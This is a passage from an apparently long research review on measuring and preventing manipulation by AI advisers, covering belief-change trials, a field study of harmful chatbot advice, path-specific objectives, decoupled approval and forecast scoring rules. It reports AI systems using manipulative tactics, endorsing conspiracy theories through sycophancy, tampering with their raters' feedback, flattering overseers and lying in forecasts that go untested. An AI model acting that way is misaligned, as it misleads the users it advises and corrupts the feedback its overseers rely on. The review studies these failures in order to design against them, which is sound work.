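Predicting the belief change directly worked better. Four language models read each conversation and the participant's first rating, then estimated the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model explained only about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Its typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 from always guessing the average change. Adding participants' personal profiles made little consistent difference. Such a model might help researchers choose conversations to examine,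 but it can't replace asking people. It would also be risky to use as a reward, because an adviser trained to maximise predicted belief change would learn to change people's beliefs whether or not its methods were honest.

### Changing someone's mind for the better

Belief change is a reasonable measure when researchers already know that the adviser is pushing something harmful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses it this way to test whether exposing an AI's tactics weakens their influence. With an ordinary adviser, a large change might only mean that people have learned something.

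In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, without telling the models to persuade anyone. Most participants discussed policy proposals, and a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and their average opinion moved by 0.94 or 1.30 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the set of questions.

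Hewitt and colleagues judged whether these changes were good by comparing them with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. This is fairly close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. On average, the AI conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not.

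This is good evidence against treating every change of belief as manipulation, but it doesn't show that these AI systems never manipulated anyone. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that two groups can reach similar averages for different reasons. An AI that frightened people into a view that informed citizens also hold would do well on this comparison. The resemblance was also incomplete, because the polls brought participants' opinions closer together, while opinions spread out slightly after the AI conversations, though not reliably more than in the control group.

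### Instructions and training

The manipulative agents in these experiments show what a model can do when someone gives it a hidden goal, not what an adviser would learn from an outcome reward. Sabour and colleagues told their agent that it would score 100 points for promoting the target option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. These points appeared only in the agent's instructions, and no training algorithm used them to change the model.

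An adviser trained on results might behave better than these agents. If plain explanations work as well as exaggerated warnings, training would not reward the warnings more. The adviser might also behave worse, by discovering a manipulative tactic that nobody has listed. The figure "one fifth", for example, is true and contains none of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

The 8.8% figure is more relevant than the 30.3% because it covers manipulative tactics the AI used without being told to, although the AI was still told which side to promote. In simulated conversations where the AI's only task was to help the user decide, 1.9% of replies contained a manipulative tactic.

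A direct test would take one model, train a copy on outcomes, give both versions the same neutral instructions and compare their conversations with similar people. If the trained copy used more manipulative tactics, that would be evidence that the training increased them. In a related 2025 experiment with about 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model on whether it had convinced users made it more persuasive. They also found that the amount of factual information in a reply mattered more than personalisation. A model may therefore become more persuasive by giving people more reasons, though someone would still need to check that the facts were accurate and fairly chosen.

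### Evidence from ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, criminals and political groups already use AI to influence people, but there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns found little sign that people had shared the material widely. AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. People outside an experiment hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong, and a campaign has to reach them first.

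This is only partly reassuring about advice. An adviser doesn't have to find an audience. The user has come to it with a question and may not ask anyone else. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people who had spoken to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

The best field evidence on such conversations comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,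 and 5% of those about health, had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Signs that the risk had turned into harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, the user had done something that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so. For a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000 conversations a day.

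These figures aren't rates of manipulation. Beliefs most often became distorted because Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought, and users often asked for more. There was also no comparison group, so some of these people might have acted the same way after talking to a friend. A Claude model made the classifications, although its ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

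Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They liked advice that may have been bad for them, as did the participants who found Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agent helpful. Evaluators therefore can't use satisfaction to measure harm, and developers who train models on it may make the problem worse.

### Designing a better experiment

To measure an adviser's effect, an evaluator needs a group that gets no advice, as in the Fitbit trial. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, this group was the participants who talked to an AI about travel, since they also answered the same questions twice. Neither Sabour and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues had such a group, so they can compare a manipulative agent with a neutral one but can't measure the neutral one's effect.

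A comparison group that talks to an honest adviser lets evaluators separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of useful conversation. The honest adviser should have the same facts as the adviser being tested and talk to people for about as long. Akbulut and colleagues' cards can't separate the two effects because they were one-sided and couldn't answer questions, so some of the AI's advantage in finance may have come from explaining the funds better. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as honest, because an adviser that says "one fifth" would make a much more lenient comparison than one that says "1.4 percentage points".

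Harm may take time to appear, so evaluators should follow up with participants later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which an AI that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood during conversations but didn't improve their longer-term wellbeing. A survey straight after the first conversation would have made the AI look beneficial. Changes in belief can also last. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the effect lasted at least two months.

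For the blood-pressure adviser, the evaluator could ask all patients, including those who refused the drug, whether they regret their decision six months later. Some will regret a sensible choice because they were unlucky with side effects. Random assignment spreads that bad luck evenly, so the evaluator should compare the rate of regret between groups rather than treat each regret as a sign of manipulation. The adviser should have no contact with patients between the decision and the survey, or it could talk them out of their regret.

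Such a trial may need thousands of patients. If 8% of patients regret their decision after honest advice and 15% do after advice from the adviser under test, about 320 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 10% regret it after the tested adviser's advice, the evaluator would need about 3,200 in each group. Measuring regret also misses patients who never find out that the adviser misled them, so some patients should see the full facts before they say whether they regret their decision.

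Raters are still necessary, because a manipulative message can fail or do no lasting damage. They should read each conversation without knowing which adviser wrote it or what happened to the patient. A rater who knows that the patient later had a stroke may see a frightening message as a fair warning, but see the same message as scaremongering if the patient stayed well. More than one person should rate each message, because even trained raters disagree. Two trained raters who labelled a sample of messages for Shen and colleagues chose the same label for the AI's tactic only 55% of the time.

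## Withholding credit for effects on the user's state of mind

A trial can reveal that an adviser manipulates patients, but only after developers have trained it. They could instead change what the training rewards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an AI system for its results, except those it achieves through certain parts of the world, such as a person's preferences. The blood-pressure adviser would then receive no reward for patients it had frightened into taking the drug.

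### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to reward correctly and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political opinions are an example, because nobody should specify which opinions a system ought to produce, and a system that set out to change them could do real damage. A part of the world can also be hard to reward because designers may have only a vague idea of what they want, the system may be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward, or the law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system earned more by moving a market price.

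Most work on this problem tries to write a better reward. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove any incentive for the system to control the delicate state, in this case the user's state of mind. The system could still change that state by accident, so their method is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that falls open when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

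Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already meet influences pulling in many directions. Fear about one's health looks less stable, because even an accurate leaflet can terrify an anxious patient. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single bad case is enough to show that it isn't.

### Scoring a message as if it had frightened nobody

To apply the method, designers choose a default action, such as sending nothing, and estimate how the delicate state would have developed after it. They then score the real action as if the delicate state had developed in that way. If *a* is the message, *ā* is the default and *Z*(*ā*) is the delicate state after the default, the score is the expected reward

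E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))].

An ordinary outcome reward uses *Z*(*a*), the state that the message really produced.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose the designers treat fear as delicate. The plain explanation frightens nobody. The exaggerated warning leads another 200 people to take the drug, 100 because they believe what it says about their risk and 100 only because they are frightened.

| What earns credit | Nothing sent | Plain explanation | Exaggerated warning |
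|---|---|---|---|
| All effects | 300 | 420 | 500 |
| All effects except those through fear | 300 | 420 | 400 |
| No effects through fear or belief | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Once fear earns no credit, the plain explanation scores 20 higher. The adviser no longer has a control incentive over fear, because it is trained as if no message could change fear. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues described such remedies as deliberately giving a system an incorrect causal model.

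If beliefs earn no credit either, no message scores higher than sending none. The adviser might still include a link for ordering the drug, since that helps people who already want it, but would have no reason to explain anything. An adviser meant to inform people therefore has to earn credit for changing beliefs, and the reward doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are true. The warning keeps half its gain in the middle row. A reassuring message that falsely denied any side effects might bring 450 people to the target without frightening anyone, and would score higher than the plain explanation.

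Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the default course of the delicate state. Designers can simulate what would have happened under a policy they trust. This is the most principled method, but it needs a good simulator. They can also use a rule for how the state usually changes, for instance that fear after a diagnosis halves every month. Or they can assume that the state stays where it was, which is reasonable only if they expect little change. The estimate must not depend on the message the adviser sent, or the adviser could gain by influencing the estimate.

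### A blocked path and a drifting audience

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a tiny simulated world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and scored the agent as if the person had stayed put, the agent took the long path.

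The agent still responds to where the person actually is. In another version, it acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. This flexibility is usually welcome, but it also means that an adviser with no incentive to frighten patients could still choose whatever works best on a patient it has already frightened by accident.

In the larger experiment, simulated recommenders chose among ten types of article for ten types of user and earned a point per click. Clicking made users more active, and users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst-scoring ones. With ordinary scores, this selection gradually favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made their tastes more predictable.

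Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, so they scored each recommender using an estimate of what those preferences would otherwise have been. All three estimation methods slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none increased training time by more than 15%. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. Users' preferences in this simulation were unstable, so removing the incentive to change them wasn't enough to protect them. The simulation assumed that people come to like what they see, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders change people's tastes.

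Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) encountered the dilemma about advice in one of the games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and signals to a receiver, who bets on what it is. The sender earns reward when the receiver bets correctly, but in a tenth of games it can earn more by getting the receiver to bet on the wrong number. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the sender's credit for influencing the bet, it stopped deceiving the receiver but also learned nothing, because influencing the bet was its only way to earn reward.

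They had more success with a method called shielding, which tests each new policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. The shielded sender learned to report the number honestly. However, the game was small enough to check every possible situation, and the shield needed a safe policy to start from. A shield for the blood-pressure adviser would also need someone to specify which false beliefs to look for. It might catch a false belief about having a stroke this year but miss that "one fifth" gives a patient an exaggerated idea of the benefit.

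### Beliefs, emotions, trust and preferences

The case for withholding credit is strongest for changes to the user's preferences. If preferences are treated as delicate, the adviser earns no credit for spending months talking a patient out of her dislike of feeling drowsy at work. It can still tell her about a similar drug that doesn't cause drowsiness, and earn credit if she takes it.

Emotions are harder, because some fear is appropriate. A man with chest pain should be alarmed, and an adviser that gets no credit for alarming him may choose a bland message that he ignores. Trust is hard for a similar reason. In the recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues left users' loyalty out of the delicate state because they thought it was fine to build loyalty through good service, but an adviser can also win loyalty in worse ways.

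Preferences also depend on beliefs. A man may want the drug only because he believes it will prevent a stroke, so correcting that belief changes what he wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think such a change generally shouldn't count as a change in his preferences, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate changes in belief from changes in preference in practice. They suggest that designers could judge a system's behaviour by how the person would evaluate it if his beliefs were correct. Designers would have to assume correct beliefs only for that evaluation. If they also assumed that every patient had chosen with correct beliefs, every message would score 420 and the adviser would again gain nothing by explaining.

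Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice. They also point out that designers have to at least partly observe the delicate state, which is hard when the state is a person's fear.

### Patients who believe the warning but feel no fear

The figure of 400 in the table is invented, and the real number would be very hard to measure. It is the number of people who would take the drug if they believed the exaggerated warning but were no more afraid than if they had received nothing. A clinic can send the warning to some patients and nothing to others, but neither group as a whole has the belief without the added fear. The clinic could look for patients who believed the warning and stayed calm, but calm people may care less about their health in general and be less likely to take any drug.

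The difficulty comes from the role of belief, which affects the choice both directly and by causing fear:

message → belief → choice

message → belief → fear → choice

To give credit for the upper path but not the lower one, designers have to assign the same patient two beliefs at once. Her choice must depend on what she believes after the warning, and her fear on what she would have believed after silence. Statisticians call a variable that has to take different values for different paths a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) recounts a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in a standard causal model with no hidden variables, researchers can work out the effect along chosen paths only if there is no recanting witness.

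Even without one, they usually have to assume that what would happen to a patient under one message is independent, in a particular sense, of what would happen to her under another. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls this assumption "impossible to verify, even in principle" without others that are equally problematic. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments can reveal the effects their method needs only over a single time step. They rely on simulations or approximations, which remove the incentive even when the estimate is wrong. But a wrong estimate can rank the messages in the wrong order. If the clinic's estimate for the warning were 430 instead of 400, the adviser would go back to sending it.

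*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a diagram of the same shape, in which standard assumptions are enough to estimate the two paths above together, but not separately. A clinic could therefore use a version that is easier to estimate, giving credit for belief and any fear that follows from it, and withholding credit only for fear that a message causes in other ways, such as through red capitals and a picture of an ambulance.

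But much of the fear caused by the exaggerated warning comes from its content. If 70 of the 100 frightened people believe they will have a stroke and the other 30 are frightened by the ambulance, the warning scores 470, which is again higher than the plain explanation. This version is easier for the clinic to measure, but it rewards the adviser for fear caused by a lie.

### Frozen preferences and decoupled approval

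Several earlier proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. For example, Everitt and colleagues considered a recommender that might change users' opinions to get more clicks. They suggested learning a model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and using the frozen model to calculate the reward. Changing the user's opinions doesn't change the frozen model, so it doesn't increase the recommender's reward. However, the model goes out of date when users change their minds for good reasons.

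*Human Control* (2023) describes another special case, for shutting a system down. The system plans for both receiving and not receiving a shutdown instruction, but ignores any effect it could have on whether it receives one.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses systems that can influence the person who rates them. In the paper's method, the system takes one action but asks for a rating of another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Training uses only that rating.

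For example, suppose an adviser sends the plain explanation and the warning equally often. A supervisor would normally rate the explanation 7 and the warning 5, but receiving the warning leads her to add 4 points to whatever she rates next. If she rates the message she has just received, the warning gets 9 and the explanation gets 7. With decoupled approval, the extra 4 points are equally likely to go to either message. On average the explanation then gets 9 and the warning 7, so training favours the explanation.

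Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, this kind of tampering doesn't affect what the system learns, as long as it shifts all ratings equally. In a simulated 3D environment, ordinary systems tampered with their feedback, while decoupled ones didn't and still performed their task well. But the assumption of equal shifts is doubtful for advice, because a frightened supervisor may come to think that frightening messages are the right kind to send. If the warning adds 6 points to her ratings of warnings and nothing to her ratings of explanations, the warning averages 8 and the explanation 7, so decoupling fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic cases.

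A later method, MONA, withholds credit for events after the current step and relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term effects. *MONA* (2025) proves that the system then has no incentive to control later states, though it still has an incentive to control the immediate state and the approval itself. An adviser trained this way would gain nothing from a months-long plan to change a patient's values, but could still gain by flattering whoever approves today's message.

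### Which version of a person should judge

Withholding credit for a change in preferences means scoring the system by the preferences the person would otherwise have had. Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask whether those are the right preferences to use. They extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that a person's evaluations can change, and compare eight objectives that differ in which version of the person does the evaluating.

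In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. Bob currently gives a score of 10 to each step without them and −100 to each step with them. Once converted, he would give 100 to each step with them. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

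Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did. Derek dreams of being a poet but never pursues it, and he would hate the life if his AI assistant talked him into it. The table shows the recommended action under each objective if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and Diana starts out tired.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Convert Bob and nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
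|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not change them | No | No |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
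| Privileged | A version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, and none may end up worse off than without the system | No | No |

Bob and Diana share a column because Carroll and colleagues gave their examples the same numbers. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might be glad if it nudged Diana. An objective based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

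Carroll and colleagues classify path-specific objectives under natural shifts. Such an objective protects Bob, but it pushes Derek into a life he will hate, because without the system he would still dream of poetry. The system gets no credit for changing his preferences, but they change anyway as a side effect of giving him what he wanted. They use this kind of case to argue that designers should worry about side effects as well as incentives, particularly since stability is hard to check.

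Shortening the system's time horizon isn't a reliable fix. It rules out long-term plans, but a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, because users' later loss of trust in its recommendations falls beyond its horizon.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only influence that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. It is the most cautious of the eight that still allow some influence, and that caution would be a serious problem for a medical adviser. If one version of a patient would come to resent having learned about her risk, the adviser might have to say nothing.

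### Limiting influence instead of ignoring it

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always satisfies its main condition. The objection is slightly unfair, because ParetoUD chooses inaction only when no alternative is better for some version of the person and worse for none. More broadly, they argue that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so designers should decide how much and what kind of influence to allow.

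They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. It should avoid setting someone's immediate wants against their deeper values, avoid outcomes that they would later reject, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. It also may not change their preferences too much or too quickly compared with some baseline, which could be no system at all or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. Finally, it may not make their factual beliefs less accurate. For each belief *b* that shapes a preference, the expected error after an interaction must be no larger than the error before it:

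E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ).

The limit on factual error partly resolves the dilemma about advice, because the adviser can earn credit for changing beliefs as long as it doesn't make them less accurate. A plain explanation that brings a patient's estimate of his risk closer to the truth would pass, but the exaggerated warning would fail, however many people it brings to the target.

Read strictly, though, the limit would also rule out good advice. A leaflet that corrected a patient's estimate of the drug's benefit would fail if it left her slightly too worried about a rare side effect, because the limit applies to each belief separately. Hourly nagging might pass, since it doesn't have to give anyone a false belief.

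The other limits also have gaps. Kanwal and Tran test whether someone would reject an outcome by using that person's final preferences, which the system may have shaped. Their measure of influence compares average preferences with and without the system, so an adviser equally likely to make a patient much keener on pills or much more hostile to them could register as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and leave designers to choose the baseline, the measures and the size of each limit.

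### Paying a persuader for changed beliefs

Other researchers are training AI systems with the incentive that path-specific objectives are meant to remove. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for changing the attitude of a person simulated by another model, in conversations about subjects such as healthcare and financial advice.

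After each reply, they ask a copy of the simulated person three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. For each question they subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and they average the three results to get *B*, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn *t* is

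(*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) / 2.

If *B* rises from −0.6 to 0.4 over a conversation, the rewards add up to 0.5 whatever happened in between. The persuader also gains 3 points if the simulated person accepts the proposal and loses 3 if it refuses, with smaller amounts for less decisive endings. A judge model then adjusts the total for the quality of the persuader's strategy.

In 120 test scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the reward for changed beliefs. A version rewarded only for changed beliefs did much worse, at 19.2%, because it made people more receptive without getting them to commit. Rather like a good counsellor, the most successful persuader began about 80% of conversations by asking about the other side's concerns, and later moved on to practical plans and requests for a decision.

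The reward for changed beliefs doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are true. A false promise earns the same reward as an accurate explanation if both make the person equally receptive. None of the questions is about whether the person feels pressured, although Liu and colleagues say such a question could be used to penalise manipulative pressure.

Simulated patients could also help designers withhold credit. A path-specific objective requires an estimate of someone's fear or preferences after each possible message, and a simulated patient can answer questions about both. Designers can also run the same simulated patient with and without the adviser's message, which is impossible with a real patient. The estimates would depend on the quality of the simulation, and simulated people can be misleading, as the Google DeepMind researchers found when they replaced their participants with a language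 model.

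## Paying for forecasts of each option and leaving the choice to the user

To avoid rewarding an adviser for results it gets by frightening a patient, developers have to estimate how frightened the patient would otherwise have been. They don't need this estimate if they reward accurate forecasts instead of results. The adviser states what would probably follow from each option, the user chooses, and the developers check the forecast for the chosen option against what happened. The adviser isn't rewarded for getting users to take up an option, so it seems to have no incentive to push anyone.

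Forecasting each option separately also helps when a forecast changes the event it describes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast makes a wave of Covid infections more likely than not, and distancing always prevents the wave. No single forecast can then come true. But a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials do. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely by changing which option people take.

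Separate forecasts also make selective framing harder. An adviser that must state the risk of disease both with and without the drug can't give a patient only the relative change, such as "one fifth".

### The quadratic score

One proper scoring rule is the quadratic score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this score is 1 minus twice the squared error. If the adviser forecasts a probability *r* and the true probability is *p*, its expected score is

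*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 2(*p* − *r*)².

The last term is the amount the adviser loses by giving a false forecast, and it is zero only when *r* = *p*. An honest adviser therefore expects to earn *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1 for a certain event and 0.5 for a coin toss. It earns more on average for predictable events, which does no harm as long as it can't influence which event it has to predict.

### A false forecast that nobody tests

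Suppose a patient will take whichever of two drugs has the better forecast. Drug A would bring her blood pressure to its target with probability 0.5, and drug B with probability 0.1.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Drug she takes | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.82 |

The adviser earns a higher expected score by lying about A, because B's failure is easier to predict (B's expected score is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82). Because no one then takes A, there are no outcomes to check the lie against, and an audit would find that the forecasts for B were excellent. Among 1,000 such patients, 400 fewer would reach the target than if they had taken A.

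The exaggerated warning could go untested in the same way, because it describes what happens to people who refuse the drug, and the people it convinces take it. In the Norwegian figures, there are 56 cases of disease per 1,000 people with the drug and 70 without it. At those rates, an honest forecast scores about 0.894 if a man takes the drug and 0.870 if he doesn't, so an adviser rewarded only for accuracy would gain slightly by frightening him into taking it.

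Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 while studying decision markets, which Robin Hanson had proposed in 1999. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and only trades on that option count. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy in a market that pays traders for improving the previous forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she reports her belief about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects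 to earn 2/9 for correcting its forecast.

A different scoring rule won't help if it treats all outcomes alike. Othman and Sandholm proved that no such rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Hudson points out that developers would want such a rule because they wouldn't have to specify how good each outcome is.

If users respond to forecasts in less predictable ways, even the forecast for the chosen option may be false. Suppose a patient will take B only if its forecast is at least 0.2, and will otherwise take A. The adviser can raise its expected payment from 0.50 to 0.80 by forecasting 0.2 for B. Records from many patients would reveal this lie, since only 10% of those who took B would reach the target, but they would never reveal the lie about A.

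### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam. Students who know which questions he is likely to mark neglect the others. They have reason to prepare for every question if he might mark any of them and gives more weight to those he rarely marks.

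Suppose the patient takes the drug with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other drug 10% of the time. An honest adviser expects

0.9 × (0.50 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.82 / 0.1) = 1.32.

Lying about A now lowers the adviser's expected earnings. When the patient takes A, a forecast of 0.05 has an expected score of 0.50 − 2(0.45)² = 0.095, so the dishonest adviser expects only 0.095 + 0.82 = 0.915. Because the selection probabilities cancel out, the adviser earns on average what it would if somebody tested both forecasts every time. It also has no stake in which drug the patient takes.

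Keeping the adviser honest requires deliberately giving some patients the worse drug. The table shows how much worse this makes outcomes for 1,000 patients when the adviser is honest. The last column shows roughly how many patients developers would need under each way of forecasting for the difference between 1.32 and 0.915 to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

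| Chance of the drug with the lower forecast | Patients who take B | Fewer at the target | Their scores are multiplied by | Patients needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 10 | 390 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 4,200 |

Making the lottery rarer protects patients but makes the training signal much noisier. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets (2023)* warns that it also exposes the decision maker to large worst-case losses. But Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs the lottery, because nobody has a reason to be accurate about an option that is never tested. The same is true with a single expert, with rare exceptions.

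Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, and may not know how likely they are to choose each one. A clinic could draw lots instead, but then the patient no longer makes the choice. Random assignment is much easier to defend when doctors don't know which drug is better, as in an ordinary clinical trial.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* describes a way to remove the advantage of predictable options without a lottery. The adviser gives the same forecasts to a group of people, and the developers penalize it by an estimate of how far each option's forecast was from the true rate among those who took that option, after correcting for chance. In the two-drug example, this penalty would average zero whether the adviser lied about A or told the truth, so the adviser would no longer gain by lying, but it wouldn't gain by being honest either.

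### Giving the adviser a share in the result

A user could instead ask for a recommendation and always follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask which payments would make an expert recommend the best option and forecast its result honestly. They prove that any such payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

Suppose a patient's reaching the target is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The adviser recommends a drug, states its expected value *m*, and receives

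*m* × *y* − *m*²/2,

where *y* is the value that the patient actually gets. This is like buying *m* shares at a price that rises with each purchase. An adviser that recommends A and states 0.5 expects 0.125. If it exaggerated A's value as 0.9, it would expect 0.045, and if it recommended B honestly, only 0.005. It therefore has reason to choose the better drug and to be honest about its value, and nobody has to take the worse one.

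Such a payment can reliably elicit only the expected value of the recommended option. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that rewarding the expert for any other detail would lead it to recommend options whose details are easy to predict. This is a serious limitation for a patient who wants to know her chances of a stroke and of drowsiness separately. Someone also has to decide how much drowsiness matters relative to a stroke before anyone can calculate the payment.

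*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* shows that a user can learn more if she knows the options differ in value by more than some minimum. She can then add a payment for accuracy that is too small to give the adviser a reason to recommend a worse option. The two drugs differ in value by 0.4. With an accuracy payment of 0.3 × (1 − squared error), the adviser expects 0.725 from recommending A honestly and 0.373 from recommending B.

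However, a share in the result is an outcome reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the decision maker always follows the recommendation, so the expert can raise the value of its shares only by recommending something better. Real patients may refuse, so an adviser could also raise that value by frightening them into taking the right drug. If the adviser held a tenth of the value in the original example, it would earn 42 for the plain explanation and 50 for the exaggerated warning.

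An adviser may also gain from a particular decision, whatever the result. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts (2011)* notes that such an adviser has a clear incentive to misreport. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an AI agent that reports its chance of success and asks permission to act. They show that the user can sometimes correct for this incentive by demanding a higher forecast than she needs.

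Suppose a user wants to approve a plan only if it has at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.08 points to the AI. Under the quadratic score, claiming 80% when the truth is 60% lowers the AI's expected score by 2(0.2)² = 0.08, which equals the value of approval. The user should therefore require a forecast of at least 80%. If the plan has a 70% chance of success, the AI will exaggerate to 80% because it loses only 0.02 by doing so. If the chance is 50%, it won't exaggerate because it would lose 0.18. The user therefore approves the right plans even though some of the forecasts are false.

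This correction requires her to know how much the AI gains from approval. If approval were worth more than 0.32 points, an AI whose plan had a 60% chance of success could gain by claiming to be certain, and no threshold would work. The model also assumes that a false forecast lowers the AI's score even if the user refuses the plan. In practice, a refused plan may never be tested, just as nobody tested drug A.

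### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson would have two AI systems forecast every option and reward each system with its own score minus the other's. The user uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then chooses the option that looks best on those forecasts. If both systems are honest about the two drugs, the user chooses drug A and each system's expected reward is zero.

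If one system lowers its forecast for A to 0.05, the patient still takes A because the other system has forecast 0.5. The expected payoff for the system with the false forecast is then 0.095 − 0.50 = −0.405. If both systems give the false forecast, she takes B and both have an expected payoff of zero. But either one could gain 0.405 by forecasting A accurately, so this arrangement isn't stable. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't help, because she would then take B and the result would test the forecast.

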